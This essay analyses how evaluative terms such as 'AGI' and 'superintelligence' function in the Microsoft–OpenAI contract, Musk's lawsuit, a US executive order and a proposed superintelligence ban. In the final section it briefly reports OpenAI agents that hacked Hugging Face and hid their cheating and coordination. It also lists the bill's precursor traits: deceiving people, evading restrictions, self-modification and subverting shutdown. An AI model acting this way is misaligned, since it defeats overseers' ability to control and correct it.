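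A $100 billion threshold makes "AGI" more precise, but it is open to Strawson's objection to Carnap that replacing a vague concept with a precise one can change the subject. OpenAI could make $100 billion by selling advertisements in a mediocre chatbot, while a system that could do nearly every job might make nothing if OpenAI gave it away.

The profit test makes sense if the clause was meant to ensure that investors got their money before they lost their rights. That is a good purpose for a contract, but it has little to do with keeping a dangerous technology out of commercial hands, and using the name "AGI" hid the difference between the two purposes.

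A panel deals with the conflict of interest better than with the vagueness. Its members may find "most economically valuable work" as unclear as anyone else, but their verdict can still settle a contractual dispute. If part of the question is evaluative, it is also better to have impartial people answer it than the company that benefits.

Under Alexandrova's rules for value judgements in science, such a panel should state its standards openly, check whether reasonable changes to them would alter its verdict, and consult the people affected. In their October announcement, the companies did not explain who would choose the experts, what evidence they would see or whether anyone could appeal. The companies could have made the panel's job much easier by agreeing in advance how to classify some test cases, such as a system that does all office work but no physical work.

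The panel also had no stated power to act unless OpenAI declared AGI. This was harmless as long as OpenAI wanted the panel to confirm AGI. But if the aim was to protect the public, someone would also need the power to raise the question when OpenAI preferred not to.

A date removes both problems, because neither company can dispute whether 2030 has ended or make it end sooner. A date works well for payments because the companies can estimate what the payments are worth, and the cap limits how much OpenAI will pay if its revenue grows faster than expected.

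A date is close to useless for the clause's original purpose. If OpenAI builds a system in 2027 that its board thinks nobody should sell, Microsoft's licence will still run until the end of 2032. The October announcement included a promise of "appropriate safety guardrails" for models developed after AGI. The April announcement doesn't mention them, although they may remain in the contract. If the companies still want that protection, they would do better to name specific dangerous abilities, such as carrying out a major cyberattack unaided, and let an independent panel decide whether a model has them.

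Contracts can also combine an uncertain event with a date, as the October terms did for Microsoft's access to research methods. That access would have ended in 2030 even if the panel had never met, so a dispute about AGI could have changed when it ended but could not have extended it past 2030.

Amazon's 2026 investment in OpenAI has a similar backstop. Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report, made during negotiations, that $35 billion would depend on either an AGI milestone or a stock market listing. The signed contract, Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), confirms only the listing condition. A "Mandatory Funding Event" can also oblige Amazon to pay, but the public copy omits that term's definition and never mentions AGI.

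GeekWire reports that Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached". That doesn't rule out a payment that starts when OpenAI reaches AGI, so the reported condition remains unconfirmed. Amazon's commitment to invest the remaining money ends no later than 31 December 2028, whatever the undisclosed event is.

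## Musk's lawsuit and how courts apply evaluative terms

OpenAI and Microsoft removed AGI from their contract before anyone had to decide whether a system qualified. Two years earlier, on 29 February 2024, Elon Musk had asked a California state court to decide that question when he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman. Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 and gave it about $38 million, but later accused its leaders of abandoning its charitable mission and started a rival company, xAI.

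### What Musk wanted a judge to decide

In the *Complaint* (2024), Musk's lawyers asked the court for "a judicial determination that GPT-4 constitutes Artificial General Intelligence". They wanted the same ruling on OpenAI's other models in development and on Q*, an unreleased project known mostly from press reports. Microsoft's licence excluded AGI, so this ruling would have meant that Microsoft had no right to GPT-4, which it had already built into its Office software. The ruling would also have helped Musk's main claim, that OpenAI had promised him it would develop AGI for humanity and not for any company's profit.

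Musk's lawyers accepted that the licence left OpenAI's board to decide whether the company had achieved AGI. They argued that the board had lost its independence in November 2023, when it fired Altman, took him back within days and lost most of its members. They predicted that the new board would keep putting off a finding of AGI.

Musk's lawyers offered thin evidence. They cited GPT-4's exam results, including a score in the 90th percentile on the bar exam and 77% on a test for wine waiters. They also quoted Microsoft researchers who thought GPT-4 "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI, but an incomplete version is not yet AGI. OpenAI's definition required a system to outperform people at *most* economically valuable work, while the lawyers argued only that GPT-4 was superior on "a wide variety" of such tasks. They also admitted that it was "not clear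 what Q* is".

The request also had a procedural weakness. Courts usually let only the parties to a contract, or people the parties meant to benefit, enforce it. Musk had not signed the licence or sued Microsoft, whose rights he wanted the judge to limit.

Musk's position is hard to reconcile with the view that "AGI" is mainly a compliment. His lawyers called AGI "a grave threat to humanity" and insisted that OpenAI had built it. OpenAI denied it. A company would normally welcome praise for its product, but this label threatened a valuable contract, which mattered more than the prestige.

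### How the case ended

Musk dropped the suit on 11 June 2024, as Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk Chooses to Abandon Suit Against OpenAI, Sam Altman* (2024) reports, but kept the right to sue again. The next day, the judge was due to hear OpenAI's request to dismiss the case. According to Local News Matters, OpenAI had called the founding agreement on which Musk relied "make believe".

He sued again in federal court that August. Extracts in HackerNoon's *Musk Challenges Legality of OpenAI's Microsoft Deal* show that he now asked the judge to declare Microsoft's licence void or, if it was valid, to rule that GPT-4, two later versions and OpenAI's next generation of models were AGI and fell outside the licence.

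The case then moved away from that question. In April 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers split it into two phases. The next month, in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (Gonzalez Rogers, 2025), she rejected the claim that the founders' emails amounted to an express contract but let Musk argue that their conduct had created an implied one. He later chose to pursue an unjust enrichment claim instead. The claims remaining in the first phase, listed in her January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, concerned charitable trust, fraud, unjust enrichment and Microsoft's part in the alleged wrongs, not whether a model was AGI.

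On 18 May 2026 a nine-person advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. The jurors had heard three weeks of testimony and deliberated for about two hours. They did not rule on the merits, according to Fortune (2026), and the verdict form described in The Decoder (2026) contains answers only about the time limit. Musk said he would appeal.

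No court has ruled on whether GPT-4 or any other model is AGI. An appeal about the time limit wouldn't require such a ruling, and Microsoft's licence had stopped depending on AGI three weeks before the verdict. The lawsuit therefore doesn't show whether a judge could have applied the term. Other evaluative words are a better guide, because courts have applied some of them for centuries.

### Rules and standards

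A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by when the law gets its content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a judge or jury gives a standard much of its content afterwards. Rules usually cost more to write, and standards usually cost more to interpret and apply.

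The distinction between rules and standards doesn't exactly match the one between descriptive and evaluative terms. Whoever set the speed limit at 55 miles per hour had to decide how much lost time to accept for more safety, but a police officer with a radar gun can enforce the limit without making that judgment again. Massey and Denton's threshold for hypersegregation works the same way.

Whether a rule is worth its cost depends largely on how often people will use it. Suppose a precise test for AGI costs $5 million to write and $100,000 to apply, while a vague clause costs $200,000 to write and $1.5 million to litigate.

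| Number of disputes | Precise test | Vague clause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.1 million | $1.7 million |
| 10 | $6 million | $15.2 million |

OpenAI and Microsoft could expect to argue about AGI once, if ever, so in 2019 they had a decent reason to leave the term vague. A regulator that has to classify every new model has good reason to define it precisely. But Kaplow also considers the burden on people who must work out what a standard requires before they act. Microsoft had to guess what the clause meant whenever it planned a product around OpenAI's models, even though nobody went to court.

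Rules can also go wrong in cases their drafters did not foresee. In 1927 Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes of the US Supreme Court tried to turn reasonable care at railway crossings into something close to a rule. A driver who couldn't otherwise be sure that no train was coming had to stop and get out to look. In *Pokora v. Wabash Railway* (1934), a truck driver had not got out, and a train hit him. Justice Benjamin Cardozo pointed out that getting out may be useless, because a train can arrive while the driver is walking back to his seat. The Court let a jury decide whether this driver had been careful enough. The reported $100 billion test for AGI could also have gone wrong in a case nobody foresaw.

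### How courts apply "negligent" and "merchantable"

"Negligent" is a good candidate for a thick term because it both describes a failure to take care and faults the person for it. Courts decide negligence cases every day, so evaluative terms can work in law.

One reason is that courts compare the defendant with an imaginary reference person. In *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), an English farmer built a haystack near his neighbour's cottages. People warned him for weeks that it might catch fire, and he replied that he would chance it. The stack caught fire and the cottages burned. His lawyers argued that he had used his own best judgement and should not suffer for lacking "the highest order of intelligence". The judges held him to the caution of a person of ordinary prudence, which they could do without asking what he valued or how clever he was.

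Precedent makes the comparison more predictable. Courts have applied the same standard to drivers, surgeons, shopkeepers and many others, so a lawyer can often tell a client how a new case will go. The first people to litigate under a new standard have no such precedents to rely on.

Expert witnesses can explain what people in a trade normally do, but the court decides what reasonable care requires. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand still held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

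American sales law treats goods as "merchantable" only if, among other things, they are fit for their ordinary purposes, so the standard depends on what the goods are for. In *Webster v. Blue Ship Tea Room* (1964), a woman sued a Boston restaurant after a bone in her fish chowder stuck in her throat. The highest court in Massachusetts consulted old chowder recipes, concluded that people who eat chowder should expect some bones, and ruled for the restaurant. The judges had to evaluate the soup only as soup, which resembles Geach's point that a good burglar is good *as a burglar*. This test is harder to extend to AGI, because nobody has settled what the ordinary purposes of a generally intelligent system are.

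The burden of proof lets a court decide a case even when a word's meaning remains unclear. In *Frigaliment v. B.N.S.* (1960), a Swiss buyer ordered chicken from an American seller and received old stewing birds. The buyer said that "chicken" meant young birds fit for frying. Judge Henry Friendly considered dictionaries, government regulations, market prices and testimony from the poultry trade, and found support for both sides. He ruled for the seller because the buyer had to prove the narrower meaning and hadn't done so. "Chicken" is a descriptive word, so replacing evaluative terms with descriptive ones would not necessarily prevent lawsuits over meaning.

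### When a term is too indefinite

Courts refuse to enforce some contracts because the terms are too uncertain. American courts usually ask whether the terms give them a basis for deciding if someone has broken the contract and what the remedy should be. Criminal law is stricter, because people who could go to prison need fair notice of what it forbids.

Two cases about the word "fair" show that a contract term doesn't fail merely because it is evaluative. In *Varney v. Ditmars* (1916), a New York architect promised an employee "a fair share of my profits". The state's highest court found this too vague to enforce. Cardozo, then a judge on that court, thought such a promise could sometimes be enforced, for example if the employee proved that a certain percentage was customary in his occupation. But this employee had offered no such evidence.

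In *Hillas v Arcos* (1932), the contract was for Russian timber "of fair specification", meaning roughly a fair mix of sizes and qualities. The sellers argued that an option to buy more the following year was too uncertain to bind them. Britain's House of Lords enforced the option. The two firms had already traded on these terms for a season, and people in the timber business could say what a fair mix was.

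The employee and the timber merchants relied on the same evaluative word, but only the merchants could point to a practice that gave it a definite meaning. OpenAI's definition of AGI falls between the two cases. No trade has a customary way to measure "most economically valuable work", but a judge could start from wages and employment figures. Courts are also reluctant to declare a contract void after the parties have acted on it for years, and Microsoft had invested billions of dollars. A judge would probably have chosen a workable reading of the definition instead of striking it out.

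### Decisions left to a party or an expert

Many contracts let one party decide whether a condition is met. The usual example is a clause that makes payment depend on the customer's satisfaction. Judges don't read such a clause as letting the customer refuse to pay for any reason they like.

In *Mattei v. Hopper* (1958), a California Supreme Court case, a developer agreed to buy land for a shopping centre if he could find tenants on leases that satisfied him. The seller backed out and argued that the developer had promised nothing, since he could always claim to be dissatisfied. The court disagreed and described two ways to read such clauses. Clauses about commercial quality or mechanical fitness are judged by whether a reasonable person would be satisfied, while clauses about taste or personal judgement require only that the party be honest. The court put the choice of leases in the second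 group and held that the developer's duty to decide in good faith was enough to make the contract binding.

A contract's wording doesn't always settle which reading applies. In *Morin Building Products v. Baystone Construction* (1983), a builder put aluminium walls on a General Motors factory. The contract made the owner's decision final, even on "artistic effect", and the owner's representative rejected the walls because the finish looked uneven in bright sunlight. The court, in an opinion by Judge Richard Posner, still upheld the use of the reasonable person test. He doubted that the parties had meant to let the owner reject an ordinary factory wall on a whim.

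If OpenAI's board had declared AGI and Microsoft had sued, the choice between these readings would have determined which evidence mattered most. On the reasonable person reading, the judge would have needed evidence about what the system could do. On the good faith reading, the most useful evidence would have been the board's minutes and emails, and the judge could have decided the case without defining AGI. The definition compares performance at work, which favours the reasonable person reading. But the companies left the decision to a board with a declared duty to humanity, which suggests that they wanted the board's judgement.

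The good faith reading also fits Musk's complaint better than the ruling he requested does. He alleged that the new board had financial reasons to avoid a finding of AGI. If he had proved that the board was dishonestly avoiding the question, a judge might have ordered it to consider the evidence properly.

The parties can instead appoint an outside expert, as OpenAI and Microsoft did in October 2025. In *Jones v Sherwood Computer Services*, an English case reported in 1992, the price of some shares depended on a company's sales. An independent accountant determined the sales figure, and the contract made it final. The sellers thought the accountant had made mistakes, but the Court of Appeal refused to reopen the question because the accountant had done what the contract required. The result would have been different if, for example, the accountant had valued shares in the wrong company.

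An expert has only the authority that the contract grants. In *Chicago Bridge & Iron v. Westinghouse* (2017), Westinghouse had bought a construction business and wanted an independent auditor to settle accounting claims worth about $2 billion. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the contract only allowed the auditor to check for changes made since the business's earlier accounts, which excluded most of Westinghouse's claims.

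An AGI panel could easily have the same problem. AI researchers are well qualified to judge how a system performs, but they have no special skill in deciding whether "most" work means most jobs or most pay. If the contract let the panel decide only how the system performs, the companies could still end up in court over what "most" means.

### What a judge would need to decide about AGI

AGI has some of the supports that make "negligent" workable, but lacks the ones that take longest to build.

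| Support | "Negligent" | "AGI" |
|---|---|---|
| Precedent | Nearly two centuries of cases | None |
| Reference person | Someone of ordinary prudence | "Humans", with no stated level of skill |
| Expert evidence | Witnesses can explain what is normal in a trade | Experts disagree about the word as well as the systems |
| Burden of proof | On the person who sues | Available as in any other case |

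The parties can write a reference person into the contract, such as a worker of median skill in each occupation. They could also agree on test cases, which would partly replace the precedents they can't create. Jurors would also find AGI harder to judge than negligence, because nearly everyone knows what it is to be careless with fire, but few people have compared a machine's work with that of a surgeon or a tax lawyer.

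Suppose that Musk's first case had gone to trial and that Microsoft had joined it. To rule on GPT-4, the judge would have needed to answer roughly these questions:

1. Can Musk enforce limits in a licence that he didn't sign?
2. Does the court decide what counts as AGI, or does it only check that the board acted reasonably or honestly?
3. Does "most economically valuable work" mean most jobs, most pay or most tasks, and as of what date?
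4. Which humans must the system outperform?
5. Does the system have to work alone, or may a person check its output?
6. Who has to prove all this, and with what evidence?

Musk would probably have lost on the merits even if he had won on the first two questions. GPT-4 mostly answered prompts, so it was hardly "highly autonomous", and its exam scores were weak evidence about work, since passing the bar exam doesn't show that it could run a client's case. A judge could have reached this result without settling the harder disputes about meaning, just as a court can find a blindfolded driver negligent without defining reasonable care for every driver.

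A stronger system would be harder to judge, and the burden of proof might decide the case. Suppose the judge measures work by pay, and the evidence shows that the system outperforms people in occupations that account for 40% of all pay and falls short in occupations that account for 35%. The remaining 25% goes to occupations such as teaching, where the experts are evenly divided because they disagree about what good work is. If the party that says the system is AGI has to prove that it outperforms people in each occupation, the total is 40% and the claim fails. If the other party has to disprove this, the disputed occupations count too, so the total is 65% and the claim succeeds.

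The judge would also have to publish reasons, which later courts could use. After several such cases, courts might apply "AGI" about as predictably as they apply "merchantable". A private panel would settle a dispute faster, but if it kept its reasons confidential, the next companies to argue about AGI would have only the definition to work from.

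## The US order renaming AI as Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". A president can change the government's vocabulary this way much faster than courts can settle the meaning of a vague term, which they do one case at a time.

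Trump's order gives a more flattering name to the same systems that the term "AI" covers in federal law. The case is unusual because nobody has to argue about which systems qualify. OpenAI and Microsoft, by contrast, reportedly kept the name "AGI" but changed the test for it.

### What the order requires

*Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) traces Trump's wish to rename AI to July 2025, when he said "I don't like the name artificial anything" and called the technology "pure genius". At the United Nations on 22 September 2026, he announced that American documents would switch to "Super Intelligence", which he said "sounds much better" and was "much more accurate". In a poll on Trump's Truth Social account, 65% of more than 50,000 votes preferred "super" to "superior". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*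 (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the order cites no other consultation.

The law firm Wiley sets out the order's scope in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

| New documents that must use the new term | Texts that stay as they are |
|---|---|
| Official correspondence | Statutes |
| Websites and other public communications | Existing regulations |
| Reports and policy documents | Existing contracts and grants |
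| Other non-statutory materials | Other documents that agencies have already issued |

All this applies only as far as the law permits. The order also commits the executive branch to "not acknowledge the usage of" the old terms where the policy applies. It is unclear what this means in practice, since an agency can hardly ignore a citizen's complaint just because it uses the term "AI". The State Department's instructions seem more workable. *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports that an internal cable extends the new wording to emails, speeches and official titles but preserves legal language and historical records.

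The order defines Super Intelligence by adopting the existing definition of "artificial intelligence" in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the United States Code. That definition covers any machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Trump had used the same definition for "artificial intelligence" in a January 2025 order (Federal Register, 2025). The meaning of Super Intelligence therefore still depends on the statutory definition of a term that officials are no longer supposed to acknowledge.

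### The reasons for the new name

Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes the order's two main reasons. The first is a factual claim that the strongest current systems no longer just copy or automate particular human abilities. The second is an evaluative claim that the government's terms for these systems should reflect "the limitless opportunities they create for the American people". Praise in a technical term is usually implicit, but here the president gave it as a reason for choosing the term.

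The factual reason is fair for the strongest systems, but the new name applies to every system the statute covers, including weak ones. This is like calling all of an air force's aircraft supersonic because its best fighters fly faster than sound.

Trump's objection to "artificial" has some merit, because the word can mean either man-made, as in artificial light, or fake, as in artificial flowers. A listener who takes it in the second sense will think that artificial intelligence isn't real intelligence. The computer scientist John McCarthy used the name in a 1955 proposal for a research workshop, long before anyone could have known how well it would fit. Someone who finds "artificial" misleading has a reason to replace it, but "machine intelligence" would avoid suggesting a fake without adding any praise.

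### Persuasive definition and its reverse

Stevenson's idea of a persuasive definition, which changes what a word describes but keeps its emotional force, helps explain Trump's order. Stevenson distinguished a word's descriptive meaning from its emotive meaning, which is roughly the power it has gained through its history to express and arouse feelings. He imagined a community in which "cultured" meant widely read and acquainted with the arts. People there admired anyone with these qualities, so the word became a compliment.

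Suppose a member of this community cares little for book learning and a great deal for imagination. He tells the others that *real* culture is imaginative sensitivity. If they accept this, they will still admire whoever they call cultured, but they will use the word for different people. He will have moved their admiration from well-read people to imaginative ones without arguing that imagination is better.

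As a way of talking about AI systems, the order does the reverse by keeping the description and changing the emotive force. Stevenson discussed this move too, in *Ethics and Language* (1944), calling it "persuasive quasi-definition". The order goes a little further by replacing the word altogether. A closer parallel is the name "Greenland". According to the Icelandic sagas, Erik the Red chose it because a good name would make people want to go there, though the name did not change the land itself.

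However, "superintelligence" was already a term of art when Trump adopted it, as Croxton (2026) points out in *'Super Intelligence'*. AI companies define it in various ways, but Giella reports that it typically refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. If we consider what happens to this word rather than to the systems, the order looks like an ordinary persuasive definition.

| What we follow | Description | Emotive force |
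|---|---|---|
| The word "culture" in Stevenson's example | Changes from wide reading to imagination | Stays the same |
| The systems that federal law calls AI | Stays the same | Becomes more impressive |
| The word "superintelligence" | Widens from superhuman systems to almost any software that makes predictions | Stays the same, at least at first |

The reverse pattern fits the order's purpose better, because Trump wanted people to think more highly of a technology rather than to change which systems the law covers. But most of the practical problems come from widening a term that was already in use. If Trump had picked a flattering name that nobody was using, such as "genius machines", his order would have been just as evaluative and would have confused far fewer people.

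The emotive force of "superintelligence" is also partly negative. Many people who use the word fear what it refers to, and Trump said of the technology, "Sometimes it might be too super." A taxpayer may feel worse about an audit if she learns that Super Intelligence, rather than ordinary software, chose her return.

### How others responded

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed a contrary order the next day, under which state agencies will keep calling the technology "artificial intelligence", whatever "rebranded or different terminology" Washington adopts. The announcement, Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), describes this as "declaring the obvious". Newsom was partly making fun of Trump. "Super intelligence is clearly not coming from the White House", he said in a statement in Newsroom America's *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation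 AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026). But he also had a practical reason to keep the old term. On the same day he signed a law that stops employers from relying solely on AI to dismiss or discipline someone, and it helps if agencies explaining the law use the same term it does.

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, objected on different grounds. In a post on 1 December, which Giella quotes, he guaranteed that from next year Congress would not use "SI" for artificial intelligence in general. He made an exception for any frontier language model that has reached "the high bar of super intelligence" or is close to it. Lieu didn't define that bar, and including models close to it makes the exception even vaguer. The exception also leaves out any superhuman system that isn't a language model, which he probably didn't intend.

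Lieu's reply is evidence about the ordinary concept. He withholds the word from most systems because they don't perform well enough, and doesn't say whether a system that did would be welcome. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence, and he can use the word without implying approval. So "superintelligence" seems to work like "intelligent" on the cancellation test, since a speaker can easily disown approval but not the claim about performance. The order's term doesn't include even the claim about performance, so someone could consistently complain that "this filter is Super Intelligence under the order, and it hardly ever works."

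This doesn't show that the everyday concept is free of evaluation, because a government can define a term however it likes. If Congress defined a "courageous act" as anything a registered firefighter does on duty, clerks could apply the definition without admiring anyone, and courage would still be a thick concept. Trump and Newsom could accept every measurement of every AI system and still choose different names. They are negotiating over a word, as the fans arguing about Secretariat were, and much of what divides them has nothing to do with AI.

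Federal officials have mostly complied, according to Giella, but in early December their departments were still using both terms. The State Department's page on Pax Silica, an initiative on the AI supply chain, called it the department's "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" but used "AI" four times further down. The Energy Department announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 Office of Science projects on its list had "AI" in their names, including AI-extended Interfacial Separations.

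Some of the pressure to comply is social. Trump has called people who still say "artificial intelligence" "the enemy". On 13 November, while a telecommunications failure was grounding flights across the country, a reporter asked Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin whether AI might be involved. "We call it 'SI' around here", he replied, though Hendrix thought he almost seemed to be joking. Outside government, Elon Musk said he would rename his company's AI unit SpaceXSI, and Mark Zuckerberg used the new term on an earnings call. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts call the term more aspirational than accurate.

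The abbreviation "SI" is also ambiguous, because it already refers to the metric system. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is updating its communications to use the new term, publishes the official American guides to that system.

### One word for a spam filter and a banned system

A spam filter appears to meet the statutory definition, which would make it Super Intelligence under the order. People give it the objective of keeping junk out of an inbox, which is a virtual environment. It predicts whether each message is junk and decides where to put it. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a ban on "superintelligence", but they use the word in a different sense that excludes spam filters.

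Defenders of the order can point out that "artificial intelligence" was just as broad, since for decades it covered both spam filters and the most powerful systems. People coped with that partly because they had a separate word for machines that far exceed human abilities, which the government now uses for all AI.

Suppose an intelligence analyst wants to warn the president that a foreign laboratory is close to building superintelligence. If she writes that it is "close to Super Intelligence", she has literally reported only that it will soon have AI, which could be as simple as a spam filter. She can use a longer phrase to explain what she means, and probably will. But officials like short names, and "Super Intelligence" and "superintelligence" sound the same in a meeting.

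Official figures could mislead people too. Suppose a department runs 400 systems that meet the statutory definition, none of them superhuman. The next year it retires 50 old filters and buys 10 systems that outperform the best people in nearly every field. Its reported use of Super Intelligence would fall from 400 systems to 360, even though it had just acquired its first 10 systems of the kind Sanders and Casar want to ban. The count would also have fallen under the heading "AI", but nobody would have taken it for a count of superhuman machines.

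Companies have a related problem, which Dickey's *AI by any other name?* describes as managing two vocabularies that may refer to the same systems in some settings but not in others. Wiley expects the new term to spread to solicitations, in which agencies invite companies to bid for work. A solicitation might ask whether the bidder supplies Super Intelligence when the bidder has promised its customers never to build superintelligence. If the bidder sells invoice software that flags likely fraud, it should answer yes, even though it has kept its promise. A judge who knew the background would understand this, but a customer who saw only the form might think the company had broken its promise.

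The double meaning could also distort the debate about a ban. An opponent could argue that a ban is unnecessary because hundreds of federal offices already use Super Intelligence safely. A supporter could quote a warning about superintelligence to frighten people about the software in their local benefits office. Both would be equivocating between the AI software that the government now calls Super Intelligence and the superintelligence that a ban would target.

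The legal risk is smaller than the risk of confusion. An executive order can't amend a statute, and if a law defines "superintelligence", courts will apply that definition whatever agencies call their software. But if a law used the word without defining it, a company accused of breaking that law could argue that Congress meant something far beyond ordinary software, and a regulator could cite the government's own usage against the company.

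### The definition due in November

The order gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose legislative language for a federal definition of Super Intelligence, including possible changes to the statutory definition of AI. In early December it was unclear whether he had done so. Giella's article, from eight days after the deadline, still gives the borrowed definition, but Kratsios could have sent the president a draft without publishing it. Only Congress could put the new language into the statute.

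Either obvious choice would be awkward for him. If he keeps the existing definition under the new name, he will be asking Congress to amend several laws, probably including the CHIPS and Science Act, without changing what any of them covers. If he adopts a demanding definition like Lieu's, the term will mean roughly what AI researchers thought it meant, but most of the software that agencies have spent the autumn relabelling will no longer qualify. Agencies would then need another name for that software, and could go back to calling it "artificial intelligence".

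## The proposed superintelligence ban and laws that use measured thresholds

An official who calls ordinary software "superintelligence" may confuse readers, but under the ban that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar have proposed, someone who misjudged what the word covers could go to prison for up to 20 years. Other laws avoid the word and regulate models by the amount of computing used to train them, which anyone with the records can check.

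### What the ban would cover

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026, before releasing its full text (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). They introduced it on 23 September, and the definition seems to have narrowed in between. Their summary of the planned bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that only match human cognition. A press release from Sanders's office the same day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, referred instead to systems that "surpass human intelligence".

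Reports of the introduced bill describe superintelligence as AI that "exceeds" or "beats" human ability. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) describes a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, and Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, adds that it must do so in most domains or tasks. These are journalists' paraphrases, so the bill's exact words might give a defence lawyer more room to argue.

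| Version | Comparison with people | Power over people |
|---|---|---|
| Summary, 3 September | Matches or exceeds human cognition across a broad range of domains or tasks | Can disempower humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government |
| Bill as reported, 23 September | Exceeds human cognition in most domains or tasks | Can destroy or disempower humanity |

Neither version, as described, specifies which people to compare the system with. Suppose testers compare a system with people in 20 areas of mental work.

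| People in the comparison | System is better | Equal | Worse | "Match or exceed across a broad range" | "Exceed in most" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median adults | 16 | 2 | 2 | Yes, with 18 | Yes, with 16 |
| Median professionals | 9 | 4 | 7 | Probably, with 13 | No, with 9 |
| The best in each field | 4 | 1 | 15 | Arguable, with 5 | No, with 4 |

The change of wording has the most effect in the middle row. The choice of people matters more than the wording, since it can decide the result under either version.

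The September summary would almost certainly have covered the best current models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, and possibly much older ones. Musk's lawyers thought GPT-4 superior to people on a "wide variety" of tasks, which is close to "a broad range". The summary also included any system that someone could "easily" modify to reach the standard, for instance by improving its memory.

The best current models probably count as superintelligence under the introduced bill if the standard is an ordinary adult, but probably not if it is the best person in each field. Roll Call notes that people generally use "superintelligence" for theoretical systems beyond any current model, which supports the higher standard. But a prosecutor could reply that Congress would have written "the best humans" if it had meant them.

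Whether a system meets the definition can also depend on how we count its abilities. Suppose a system outperforms people at programming and nothing else. On a list of ten domains, it outperforms people in one. If someone divides programming into 30 tasks and leaves the other nine domains whole, it outperforms people on 30 of 39 items. A definition that refers to "domains or tasks" allows either count.

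A system can also qualify because it can destroy or disempower humanity, regardless of how it compares with people at other tasks. This ability depends partly on the system's surroundings. A model that has it when connected to thousands of computers and a laboratory might lose it on a single machine with no network. Evaluators also can't test for it directly, so they would have to rely on partial evidence. For example, Axios reports that the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face tried to hide their cheating and coordination. This is evidence that they could work together against their supervisors' wishes, but taking control of a country would require much more.

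"Destroy" is clear enough, but "disempower" seems partly evaluative. Suppose people gradually let AI systems run their banks, hospitals and courts, and most of them like the results. One observer says they have lost control of their lives, while another says they have delegated dull work and can take it back whenever they like. If they can't take it back, that fact settles the dispute. But even if they can, the observers may still disagree about whether people have been disempowered, because they have different views about how much people ought to decide for themselves.

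### Precursors of superintelligence

The part of the bill most likely to reach current models doesn't require superintelligence. As Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains, the bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. Reason and Roll Call between them identify five:

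- automating or greatly accelerating AI research and development
- getting around restrictions to hack into computers
- helping people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving people
- modifying its own functions

The 3 September press release also mentioned subverting shutdown commands, which may be the sixth.

Reason argues that the bill would outlaw AI that leading companies already have, and quotes the sponsors' statement that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". On its reading, people could dispute whether a model "greatly" accelerates research, but not whether it automates research. That is a little too quick, because people can automate all of a process or only part of it. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI systems were completing 26% of its internal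 research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Those systems, and perhaps the code-completion software of 2021, fall under the clause if partial automation is enough, but not if it requires automating the whole process.

The word "greatly" is no easier to apply. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Reason reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. If the old speed was 100 and the new speed is 200, AI accounts for between 50 and 100 of the increase, so the speed without it would be between 100 and 150. On these figures, AI makes progress at least a third faster and at most twice as fast. Two people could accept these figures and still disagree about whether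 a third faster is "greatly" faster. Their disagreement could be due to ordinary vagueness, as with "tall", but someone who thinks faster AI research is dangerous has a reason to set a lower threshold.

The clause on deception could cover much more than its sponsors want. Pluribus, a poker program from 2019, beat professional players partly by bluffing, which can give people false beliefs about its cards. Its makers trained it in eight days with about $150 worth of computing. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and hoped for "medical breakthroughs", so he presumably doesn't object to poker programs. A judge could exclude Pluribus by reading "deceive" as *wrongfully* deceive, but the word would then be thick, and jurors would have to decide which deceptions are wrong.

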